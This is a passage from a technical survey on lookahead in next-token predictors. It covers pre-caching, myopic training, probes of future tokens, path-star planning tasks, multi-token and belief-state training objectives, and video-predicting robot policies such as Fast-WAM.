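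This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 experiment because the larger models were not trained from scratch, which would have taken too much data. Both versions started from published, ordinarily trained Pythia models and continued training on 10 million short sequences. The measured gap may be too small, since the myopic versions inherited features that earlier pre-caching had produced. It may also be too large, if big models need longer retraining to adjust to the new rule. The gap's growth with model size is suggestive, but it is not enough to extrapolate to today's much larger models.

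Wu and colleagues also measured the gradients during the original training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The gradient from the immediate prediction was consistently larger than the combined gradient from all later predictions.

### Two jobs for one hidden state

If a hidden state has to both predict the next token and store information for later ones, giving each job its own hidden state might help. Monea and colleagues insert an extra slot after every token. The token's own slot stores information that all later positions can read, while the extra slot makes the prediction and becomes unreadable after 64 tokens. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

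The gain seems to grow with model size because of the additional computation, rather than because the two jobs conflict more in larger models. Monea and colleagues also trained a control with the same extra slot, in which that slot did both jobs, and the separated model beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. This steady part of the gain is close to the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found with a different method, so the conflict appears to be real but small.

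Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, went further and used separate weights for storing information and predicting the next token, which makes it easier to see what the storing part keeps. A probe of the storing part's final layer predicted the next token about as well as a baseline given only the current token. The storing part did keep a record of the previous token at each position.

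That record lets a model copy from earlier text. Suppose "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text and "Dr" appears again later. The position of "Okafor" records that "Dr" preceded it, so the predicting part can look up that position and find the name. When Kim disabled the three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that contributed most to the record, the loss on tokens that the model could have copied this way rose by 0.095 to 0.202. Disabling other heads raised it by at most 0.02.

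The stored information here is about the past, so a model can prepare for later tokens without forming any expectation of what they will be. Evidence of pre-caching is therefore not by itself evidence of a plan.

### Tracing a feature to its gradients

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask instead which gradients produced a particular feature, meaning a direction in the hidden state that a linear probe can read. For a hidden state at one position and layer, they divide the gradient into three parts:

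- The direct part passes through that hidden state to the prediction at the same position.
- The pre-cached part passes through it to predictions at later positions.
- The shared part does not pass through it at all, but still changes it, because every position uses the same weights.

Wu and colleagues did not separately study the effect of sharing weights across positions. This sharing means that a feature can appear at a position where nothing uses it, because the same weights compute it at other positions where it is useful.

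To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit probes to it, and then repeat the training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run they compute

mismatch = ½(w·h − w·h*)²

where w is the direction of the feature, h is the present hidden state and h* is the hidden state in the finished model. They then calculate how much each part of the weight update shrinks the mismatch, and add this up over the whole run.

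Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two small tasks. In the first, the model sees ten random tokens and must then output the most frequent one ten times. In the second, it must output the token that most often followed "A". Knowing the most frequent token so far, or whether the previous token was "A", doesn't help predict the random tokens, yet ordinary models represented both facts while processing them. Blocking the pre-cached gradients while also using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence produced the weakest representations. On the second task, which needs a record of previous tokens like the one Kim found, myopic models reached 76% accuracy, compared with at least 99% for the others.

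A network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also learned to represent squares that didn't affect which moves were currently legal. Direct gradients had no detectable influence on how it learned these squares. Pre-cached and shared gradients both contributed, with shared gradients contributing more, so much of this learning came from reusing weights that were useful elsewhere. The result comes from a single training run.

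Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary models 2.53, a gap more than six times as large as the one for GPT-2. But the two studies cut the gradients at different points. When attention reads an earlier position, it first transforms that position's hidden state with a set of weights. In the method of Wu and colleagues, these weights still learn from the later position, so a myopic model can learn to make good use of breadcrumbs. Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after this transformation, which blocks that learning. Their larger gap may partly reflect a model that is bad at reading earlier positions, so the two gaps can't be compared directly.

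In the story models, features for grammar, such as whether a word is a noun, came mainly from direct gradients. In the middle layers, pre-cached gradients contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a word was.

### Readable futures in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large language model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute that needs only the finished model. They took about 14,500 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks hidden states down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time.) They removed each feature at a position where it was strongly active and computed

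Q = (change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

over a window of ten following tokens. A high Q suggests pre-caching. One feature for class and method definitions in computer code had a Q above 13,000, so it affected almost exclusively what came later. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011. Features related to code or formal structure were especially common at both extremes.

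Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from the same hidden states, and checked which features these maps relied on. If pre-caching made future tokens readable, the maps should rely more on features with a high Q. The correlation between reliance and Q was negative at every distance, meaning that the features the maps relied on most tended to be the ones that mattered most for the present token.

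Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that future tokens can be decoded from the model's representations because of breadcrumbs, not implicit planning. The conclusion about breadcrumbs is well supported for this kind of readout. When a linear probe predicts a token a few positions ahead in ordinary text, the most likely explanation is that predicting nearby tokens uses similar information, so the probe's success may be only a by-product of the model predicting the next token.

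The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. Q describes the finished model. It only approximates what happened in training, and the approximation assumes that the model fits its data perfectly. The experiment covers one layer of one fairly small model and misses any effect that starts more than ten tokens later. Even with a negative correlation across thousands of features, a few of them could still prepare for a particular future word.

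### Plans that help at once

A more basic problem is that planning a later word can also help predict the next token. Qwen-3 14B's early representation of "accountant" helps it predict "an", so direct gradients reinforce that representation, and myopic training would too. Hanna and Ameisen note that Wu and colleagues study representations that do not help with the next token. Under the definitions above, "accountant" could count as a breadcrumb, even though it is a clear example of a planned word influencing the choice of an earlier one. Finding little pre-caching therefore doesn't rule out this kind of planning, so researchers have to test for it by intervening on the planned word.

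Future words also seem easiest to decode from a model's hidden states where the current choice depends on them. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe to predict the word after "a" or "an" from the hidden state from which the model chooses the article. In late layers, the probe's top five predictions included the correct word up to about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions.

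In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes on ordinary text became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This average is a sensible baseline, but it mostly covers positions where words further ahead don't matter yet, so it cannot show what a model does when a task forces it to look ahead.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared such tasks directly. They compressed hidden states into short codes and estimated how much information the codes from before the answer share with the codes for each later token. This measure also captures relationships that a linear probe would miss. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

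In a second task, a small transformer read a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from a start to a goal, such as 1, 11, 8, 2. Before the model wrote anything, its hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point (8) than about the first (11). That makes sense if the model works backwards from the goal, since 11 is a good first step only because it leads to 8, which leads to the goal. The model learned this from next-token prediction alone, without a modified objective that rewards predicting several tokens at once.

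Each puzzle also had a second correct path that the model did not write. On the short puzzles, which it solved 92% of the time, its hidden states held 7.6 times as much information about this unused path as about a wrong one. On longer puzzles, the ratio fell to 1.45 and the accuracy to 60%. The model therefore kept some information about the unused path, which it would need to compare the two. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only what the hidden states contain. They did not test whether altering the information about one path would make the model switch to the other.

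## Training language models to predict further ahead

Next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, but on some simple planning tasks it fails even with hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers have therefore tried training objectives that make a model predict more of what follows from a single hidden state. Models trained this way often solve the simple tasks, but they improve less on ordinary text and sometimes get worse.

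### A first step that training does not teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task called path-star. In a path-star graph, several arms lead outwards from one start node, and the goal is the last node of one of the arms. The model reads the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. A small example with two arms might be

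8→5, 4→7, 1→9, 2→8, 4→2, 7→1; start 4, goal 5

The correct answer is 4, 2, 8, 5. Only the step from 4 is difficult, because 4 could lead to 7 or to 2. Working backwards from 5 makes that step easy, since only 8 leads to 5, only 2 leads to 8, and only 4 leads to 2.

During training, the model predicts each node of the answer after seeing the correct nodes before it. When it predicts 8, it sees "4, 2", so it only has to find the connection that starts with 2 and copy the other end. The same rule then gives 5. The model soon learns this rule, which follows the arm without using the goal.

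The later nodes then produce almost no error, so the model stops learning about the route from them. Only the loss on the first node still rewards tracing the path back from the goal, and it doesn't reward a partly correct trace. One wrong step leads to an arbitrary node, which makes the model's answer no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, the model would have to find one correct combination among 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that this search grows exponentially with the number of steps, under assumptions that rule out, for instance, helpful earlier training.

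Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a model has perfected the rule of following the arm, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a rule that ignores even one bit does no better than chance. Gradient-based training is known to be bad at such problems.

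Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On graphs with five arms, all three models fitted their training data perfectly but wrote the correct path in 19 to 20% of tests, no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random arm, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time.

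Here the model fails at the first choice, so checking and correcting its later output would not reveal a learned plan. This failure differs from the accumulation of small errors, for which people often criticise next-token models. For example, an error rate of 1% per token gives an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

GPT-2 Large, already trained on ordinary text, could learn the task with either of two changes to the training. The first was to have the model write the path backwards. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens, so the model had to work out the whole path from the prompt.

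| Training of GPT-2 Large | 2 arms, 5 nodes each | 5 arms, 5 nodes each | 10 arms, 5 nodes each | 2 arms, 20 nodes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 49.2% |
| Path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Teacherless | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

The node counts include the start node. In teacherless training, the model learned the nodes near the goal first, as it would if it worked backwards from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan reason that the model must therefore compute and store the whole path before it outputs the first node, though they did not test this by changing its hidden states.

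Teacherless training is also unreliable. The two models trained from scratch scored 0% on every graph, except that one solved the smallest. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise describes the method as inconsistent, but treats its successes as evidence that giving the model the correct earlier nodes causes the problem.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that training on stories causes a similar problem. When a story reveals that a friend's betrayal was a trick, a model could learn to write that explanation from the events before it without learning to plan the betrayal with the explanation in mind.

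### Several predictions from one state

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct earlier tokens but asks for more at each position. In the version that Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, introduced, most of the network forms a shared trunk. On top of it sit n separate heads, each a small network that predicts one of the next n tokens. The loss is

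Lₙ = −Σₜ [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂ | hₜ) + … + log pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ | hₜ)]

where hₜ is the trunk's hidden state at position t and pᵢ is the prediction of head i. With n = 1, this is the ordinary loss. After training, one can discard the extra heads and let the model write one token at a time as usual.

All the heads depend on the same trunk, and none of them receives the tokens between the current position and the one it predicts. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the first head has to predict "an" and the second has to predict "accountant". Training the second head therefore directly rewards an early representation of the noun, even if the article would be the same for any noun.

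Gloeckle and colleagues argue that the loss also gives more weight to choices that affect later tokens. Suppose the next two tokens, B and C, are easy to predict once a hard choice, A, is known. With three heads, the model has to predict A from three positions before the choice, B from two of them and C from one. Six difficult predictions then depend on the choice, compared with three for a token that has no effect on what follows. With n heads, the numbers are n(n + 1)/2 and n.

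In path-star, the second head cannot just follow the arm, because the model has not yet seen the first node. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on graphs with two arms. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. Adding one extra head raised it to 100% with half a million examples, even though the models used only their first head when tested.

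### Working backwards from the goal

Huang and colleagues then studied how a second head leads to this solution, using a simplified transformer with two layers. Their graphs have two arms with only three nodes each, including the start, and the prompt ends with the goal followed by the start. In one of their examples, the input is

3→7, 6→0, 7→2, 3→6; goal 0, start 3

and the correct next node is 6. The trained network finds it as follows:

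1. At the final position, which holds the start node 3, the first layer looks one position back and picks up the goal, 0.
2. The first layer also looks one position back elsewhere in the list, so at the 0 in "6→0" it picks up 6.
3. The second layer searches the list for 0, finds that position and copies the 6 stored there.

An ordinary next-token model of the same size could represent this solution too, but Huang and colleagues prove that training pushes it in the wrong direction. At the start of training, the second layer averages over all positions. The correct node, 6, is somewhere in the list but never in the position just before the end, which holds the goal. The gradient therefore trains the first layer to attend anywhere except one position back.

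With a second head, the model also has to predict the token after 6, which is the goal. Since the goal is always one position back, the first layer can learn to look there before the second layer has learned anything. Once the first layer does this, the second layer only has to learn to match the goal with its other appearance in the list.

The proof trains the layers one after the other and fixes which layer each head reads. The second head reads the first layer, whereas the heads of Gloeckle and colleagues read the output of the whole trunk. On longer paths, the second token isn't the goal, so the argument doesn't explain why one extra head was enough on arms with five nodes. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes each.

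The solution in the proof makes a farsighted choice by tracing one route back from the goal, without examining the other arm. A model can therefore go from guessing to a perfect score on path-star without learning to compare actions by their consequences.

Huang and colleagues also tested tasks with more than one hard decision. In binary trees, the path branches at every intermediate node, so following the arm no longer works. Ordinary models improved on these trees with more data and parameters, though models with extra heads still did better in most settings. Branching at every step may give models more to learn from in ordinary training, which might also help explain why ordinary training worked on the path-finding puzzles of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues.

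In 3-SAT, a model has to set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 28.2% with two heads and 87.5% with seven. On Countdown, where a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

### Joining paths in a familiar graph

A model may also have to plan in a graph that it learned during training. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) took the training and test paths in each experiment from the same fixed graph. The prompt gives only the start and the goal, so the model has to store the graph's connections in its weights. The hard cases are pairs of nodes that no training path connects. For instance, a model may have seen paths from A to B and from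 B to C, but none from A to C.

Their theory uses a one-layer transformer that always attends to the goal. It scores each node k as a possible next step by adding two numbers:

score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(goal, k)

Training makes M large for nodes connected to the current one and V large for nodes from which the goal can be reached. But ordinary training makes V large only for nodes that appeared on a training path to that goal.

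To predict two steps ahead, the model passes these scores through another table, T:

score₂(k′) = Σₖ score(k) · T(k, k′)

If the model gives too little probability to the node k′ that comes two steps later, training raises T(k, k′) for nodes k that already have high probability as the next step. T thus comes to encode which nodes are connected, and the same kind of error then also raises V(goal, k) for nodes k connected to k′. The model can then learn that k leads to the goal because its neighbour k′ does, even if no training path to that goal passed through k.

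Zhong and colleagues tested this on graphs with 100 nodes. In the harder cases, the start was two or three steps from the nearest node that a training path had shown leading to the goal:

| Training | Training paths connect start and goal | Two steps away | Three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| Two heads, as in Gloeckle and colleagues | 92.0% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
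| Improved two-token version | 94.6% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

During training, the improved version uses the correct next token as an input to the second prediction. It also replaces the simple table T with a six-layer transformer. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, the simple two-head version did worse than ordinary training at all five training set sizes. With the largest set, it scored 76.3%, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and 85.7% for the improved version.

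V is a stored prediction, much like the successor representation, so it would be out of date if a connection closed after training.

Ordinary next-token training can also solve path-star if the graph is stored in the model's weights. *Deep Sequence Models Tend to Memorize Geometrically* (2025) describes a version in which the graph stays the same and the model memorises its connections. The paper proposes that the model arranges its representations of the nodes according to the structure of the whole graph, including nodes that never appear together in training, so that choosing the right arm takes one step instead of a long chain of look-ups. The original path-star result therefore applies to new graphs that the model reads in its prompt. It does not rule out that next-token training can teach a model to choose a first step toward a distant goal.

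### States that summarise the future

Even perfect multi-token prediction does not require a hidden state to contain everything the model knows about the future. Suppose that after one opening, the next two tokens are always the same (00 or 11), and after another they always differ (01 or 10). In both cases, each token is 0 half the time. Separate heads that each predict one token can therefore make perfect predictions from the same hidden state for both openings, although the two openings have no possible continuation in common. The model can still choose the second token correctly because it can use attention to look back at the opening when it writes that token.

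A state that does contain everything is called a belief state. Formally, hₜ is a belief state if

P(all later tokens | hₜ) = P(all later tokens | all tokens so far)

Hu and colleagues prove that neither next-token nor multi-token prediction guarantees one. Their Belief State Transformer uses a second network that reads the end of a text backwards. From the beginning and the end together, the model predicts both the token after the beginning and the token before the end:

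L = −log p(xₜ₊₁ | Fₜ, Bₜ₊ₖ) − log p(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | Fₜ, Bₜ₊ₖ)

Here Fₜ summarises the text up to position t, and Bₜ₊ₖ summarises the text from position t + k onwards. If the given ending is empty, the model must predict the last token of the text from Fₜ alone. It can then predict the second-to-last token from Fₜ and the last token, and so on back to position t + 1. A perfectly trained Fₜ must therefore contain enough information to produce the whole continuation.

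In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the Belief State Transformer solved three versions of the path-star task, with two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes, and two arms of 20 nodes. It was given an empty ending during testing, so it had no extra information. Teacherless training solved only the first version. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward network or the prediction of the token before the end, the model went back to guessing.

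Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, get the same guarantee without a second transformer. They add a small network f that predicts the next hidden state from the present one and the next token:

f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁

The transformer can compute hₜ₊₁ using any earlier token, but f receives only hₜ and the new token. For f to predict hₜ₊₁ correctly, hₜ must contain everything in the earlier text that affects hₜ₊₁. If both f and the next-token prediction are perfect, one can start from hₜ, pick a token, use f to get the next state, and repeat to the end of the text, so hₜ is a belief state. Teoh and colleagues report gains over next-token training in tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language modelling. The small network can also draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once, which makes generating text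 up to 3.3 times faster.

Mahajan and colleagues developed future-summary prediction, in which the main model learns to predict a summary of the text that comes later. The summary is the hidden state of a separate language model trained to read text from right to left.

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, compared several of these objectives on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Their own method predicts the hidden state that the model itself will have a few tokens later, without seeing the tokens in between. They tested Countdown with new targets and a set of 22 general language tasks called CORE:

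| Objective | Countdown, best number of steps ahead | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 46.4% | 40.4 |
| Separate heads, one extra layer each | 58.1% | 39.3 |
| Separate linear heads | 58.9% | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek's version, with heads in sequence | 55.4% | 35.8 |
| Future summaries | 34.9% | 40.3 |
| LightMTP, one target | 56.7% | 40.1 |

The future-summary result is unreliable because the three training runs scored 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7%. CORE scores from ordinary training varied by about 0.7 points from run to run, so the CORE scores for future summaries and LightMTP are practically the same as those for next-token training.

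Czinczoll and colleagues also checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation that a model wrote. Models trained with LightMTP or the methods with several heads kept it reachable more often than models trained the ordinary way. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that these models plan ahead. The models' first steps do take account of what comes later, but a model that had learned well which numbers are useful could produce the same result without comparing solutions.

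### Shared futures and illegal moves

Training a model to predict further ahead can also teach it false connections. Suppose the only routes in the training data are A→C→E and B→D→E. At A, a two-token model is trained to predict that E comes two steps later. It learns that both C and D lead to E, so raising the score of either one makes E more likely. Training then strengthens D as a next step from A, although A doesn't connect to D.

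In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove, under a linear approximation of training, that multi-token prediction pulls together the hidden states of situations with the same future. This also happened in a small linear model built for the paper. The effect is useful if the situations are equivalent, but it can also make a legal move harder to distinguish from an illegal one.

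In larger transformers the harm was small but grew with the number of tokens predicted. On a random graph with 100 nodes, the total probability of illegal moves rose from 0.5% with ordinary training to 1.5% with four-token prediction. On a street-like graph it rose from 0.2% to 1.1%. The researchers then made the model's prediction for a later step match the hidden state it reaches after reading the correct tokens in between. This reduced the four-token figures to 1.0% on the random graph and 0.6% on the street-like graph.

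They also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Ordinary training produced valid routes 99.3% of the time and four-token prediction 99.7%. Another test compared two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination. A model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The ordinary model generated continuations after one route but gave only 10.8% of them a probability above 1% after the other. Four-token prediction raised this to 11.9%, and the best version of the remedy raised it to 14.3%. A model with an accurate map would score 100%, so even the models trained to predict further ahead did not represent the city consistently, though they nearly always found valid routes.

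### Code, ordinary text and larger models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on computer code. Multi-token prediction made the smallest models worse and the larger ones better. At 13 billion parameters, it solved 17% more problems on the programming benchmark MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval. Predicting further ahead did not always help. At 7 billion parameters, the share of MBPP problems solved on the first attempt rose from 30.0% to 33.8% when models predicted four tokens at once, but only to 30.7% with eight.

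The results on ordinary text were weaker. On six standard language benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model did as well with two-token prediction as with next-token prediction, and slightly worse with four-token prediction. On grade-school mathematics, two-token prediction did better than next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion.

Some of the benefit may come from learning earlier the useful features that ordinary training also finds. On children's stories, two-token prediction made models with up to 30 million parameters much better at completing a name that had already appeared. At 100 million parameters and above, next-token models did just as well. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that once a model has learned to copy from earlier text, predicting the next token is enough to maintain the skill.

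DeepSeek used the method at a much larger scale, training its V3 model to predict one additional token. A company may adopt multi-token prediction only for its speed, because the extra heads can draft tokens for the model to check. This made a 7-billion-parameter model three times faster at writing code. Even training aimed at speed may affect what the hidden states contain. In *SEED*, Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) trained the last few layers of a model to draft tokens quickly and found that its hidden states then carried more information about future tokens.

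## Robots trained to predict video

Robotics researchers have trained policies to predict both the robot's actions and what its cameras will see, an objective similar to multi-token prediction. Future camera images depend on objects and physics as well as the robot's actions, so researchers can use these policies to test whether learning to predict the environment improves immediate decisions.

### One network, two predictions

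A robot policy typically receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". It returns an action chunk, a short series of motor commands that the robot carries out before the policy runs again. Hou, Li and colleagues note in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) that chunks keep movements coherent and limit the build-up of small errors.

A world action model is a single network that learns to predict both future video and actions. Its training loss is

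L = L_act + λL_vid

where L_act is the error on the actions, L_vid is the error on the video, and λ sets how much the video counts.

Many of these models learn both predictions by flow matching. Let y be either an action chunk or a compressed stretch of video. Training mixes y with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

y_t = (1 − t)y + tε

The network receives the mixture and learns to output ε − y, the direction from the clean data to the noise. At run time it starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes several steps in the opposite direction, which is called denoising. Each step needs another forward pass, and video has far more tokens than an action chunk, so generating the video takes up most of the run time.

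Robot models trained to predict video differ in whether and how they use it at run time. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes "imagine-then-execute" models, which generate a video first and then work out the actions that would produce it. Other models generate video and actions together. A third kind predicts video only as an auxiliary training objective, so it has no predicted video to follow at run time. Video prediction helps such a model only if the training has left something useful in its hidden states.

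### Acting without the video

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested how much of the benefit survives when the video is gone. Their model combines Wan2.2-5B, an open video generator, with a smaller network for actions. An attention mask determines which tokens can read which:

- Tokens of the current frame read only one another.
- Tokens of future frames read one another and the current frame.
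- Action tokens read one another and the current frame.

The network doesn't use the future frames when it processes the current frame or computes the actions, so removing them at run time doesn't change the actions. But during training it uses the current frame to predict the future ones, so the video loss changes how it processes the current frame, just as an error at "Norwegian" changes the computation at "Oslo".

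Yuan and colleagues compared this model with three variants. One generates video and actions together, one generates the video before the actions, and one is trained without the video loss. They tested all four in simulation on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and LIBERO, which has 40 tasks for a single arm.

| Variant | Video loss in training | Video at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
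|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video loss | No | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training without the video loss lowered success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. Generating the video at run time changed success by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

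The video loss had a larger effect on a real robot folding towels, where the variant trained without it succeeded 10% of the time. Fast-WAM and the two variants that generate video all did far better, with similar results to one another. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute an action chunk, compared with 810 milliseconds for the variant that generates the video first.

Generating video can greatly raise or lower success on individual RoboTwin tasks, though the gains and losses nearly cancel out in the average. Fast-WAM succeeded in 93.5% of trials at pressing a stapler, while both variants that generate video succeeded in only a little over half. At moving a can to a pot, those variants succeeded in about 98% of trials and Fast-WAM in 89%.

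Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly because it improves the model's representations during training. Their results support this for tasks like those in the training data.

### Unfamiliar scenes and tasks

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, compared two of these designs on less familiar tasks. Both used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and differed only in the attention mask. During denoising, the actions can attend to the future frames in the explicit design, but only to the current frame in the latent design, as in Fast-WAM.

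| Test | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Perturbed scenes | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Held-out tasks, seen only on video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The perturbed scenes come from LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the lighting, the camera angle, the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting position. For the held-out tests, Zhou and colleagues trained on three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each group. In the last row, the video part of the model also trained on recordings of the held-out tasks, without the motor commands.

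Those recordings raised the success of the explicit design by 63.65 points and that of the latent design by only 3.80. The mask may explain the difference. Both designs can learn from the recordings how the scene should change. The explicit design's action network has already learned from other tasks to turn a predicted change into movements, so it can use a prediction about a new task. The latent design's action network has never received such a prediction, so the network as a whole may represent how the drawer should open without being able to use this to open it.

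The latent design's good score on familiar tasks could therefore come from a learned habit. As in the maze tests, the designs perform differently when the situation changes in a way the robot has not practiced.

### A prediction made from noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the model must generate. They took a model trained with the explicit design, which normally makes ten denoising passes, and stopped its video network early. The action network kept using the last available hidden states for its remaining steps. They ran this only on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four groups of tasks.

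After one pass, the model scored 26.4 points higher than the latent design on perturbed scenes and 89.8 points higher on held-out tasks seen only on video. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points on any of the four tests, and slightly lowered the score on perturbed scenes.

This is surprising at first, because the inputs at the future positions are pure noise during the first pass. But the network still has the current frame and the instruction. During training it must predict ε − y even when t is 1 or close to it, where the mixture contains almost nothing of y. If the network minimises its squared error at t = 1, its output is

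ε − E[y | current frame, instruction]

The noise ε is the input, so the network has to compute only the remaining term, which is the average of all the futures that could follow. Suppose a cup ends up on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. The first pass would then predict something like a faint cup on each side, and later passes would settle on one side and sharpen the picture. If the instruction already specifies the left, little remains undecided, and the first pass may contain nearly everything the action network needs. On this account, further passes should help more when several very different futures remain possible.

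The hidden states at the future positions thus contain the useful prediction after one pass, before the model has produced any video. Like successor features, this prediction averages over what usually follows, but the network computes it anew for each scene.

The future positions could also help merely by giving the network extra room to compute. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the noise with zeros or with learned vectors, while still training the video part as before. These changes kept the extra positions but removed most of the benefit:

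| Input at the future positions | Perturbed scenes | 10 demonstrations | Held-out tasks seen on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.5% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned vectors | 59.8% | 87.6% | 10.6% |
| Zeros | 65.3% | 89.6% | 9.8% |

The video generator had learned to turn noise into predictions, but its training had never included the other two inputs. Extra room alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

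Zhou and colleagues built a model called Simple-WAM on this finding. It makes one pass over pure noise, and half of its training examples also use pure noise. It succeeded on 79.5% of the full set of perturbed tasks, while the explicit design succeeded on 67.7%. It took 74.7 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 286.9 for the explicit design and 62.0 for the latent one. In tests on a real two-armed robot, with changed lighting, objects and backgrounds, Simple-WAM completed 69.2% of the sub-goals, the explicit design 68.3% and the latent design 25.2%.

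Zhou and colleagues suggest that a change in what the camera sees can corrupt a generated video, whereas noise contains no prediction to corrupt. Other work also finds that generated futures can hurt performance. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026), policies that could read the generated video scored about 15 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than matched policies that could not, but 2.33 and 4.00 points lower on a set of familiar humanoid tasks. *Utility-WAM* (2026) describes a model that uses generated futures selectively because they can interfere with subtasks that require precision.

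### Future information that actions ignore

The latent design could fail because its hidden states contain too little information about the future, or because the model doesn't use that information to choose actions. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in Fast-WAM. They trained linear probes to predict how the scene would change, and compared models trained with and without the video loss. The video loss made these changes easier to decode, especially from the deeper layers.

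They then removed this information from what the action network reads. They first subtracted the part of the future change that the robot's current state and actual action could explain, to avoid removing facts about the robot's own movement. Then they erased the directions that carried the rest, in four neighbouring layers at a time. This changed the robot's actions less than starting denoising from different random noise normally does.

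This suggests that Fast-WAM barely uses a prediction that a probe can read. It isn't proof, because the other layers were intact and could have supplied the same information. The subtraction also leaves in place any information about the future that overlaps with the robot's own action.

Yet in experiments by Wang and colleagues, the video loss raised this architecture's success rate on familiar LIBERO tasks from 81.9% to 97.6%. If the actions hardly use the predicted change, learning to predict video probably helps by improving how the network represents the present scene, such as where an object is or which part of a drawer can move. This can improve a reflexive decision without any lookahead.

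Wang and colleagues next gave the action network a way to read the prediction. Their model, RelayWAM, has small extra layers that select information from the current frame's hidden states and pass it to the actions. It has no tokens for future frames at run time. On LIBERO-Plus, they tested the video loss with and without these layers:

| Model | Without the video loss | With the video loss |
|---|---|---|
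| Without the extra layers | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| With the extra layers | 56.4% | 72.0% |

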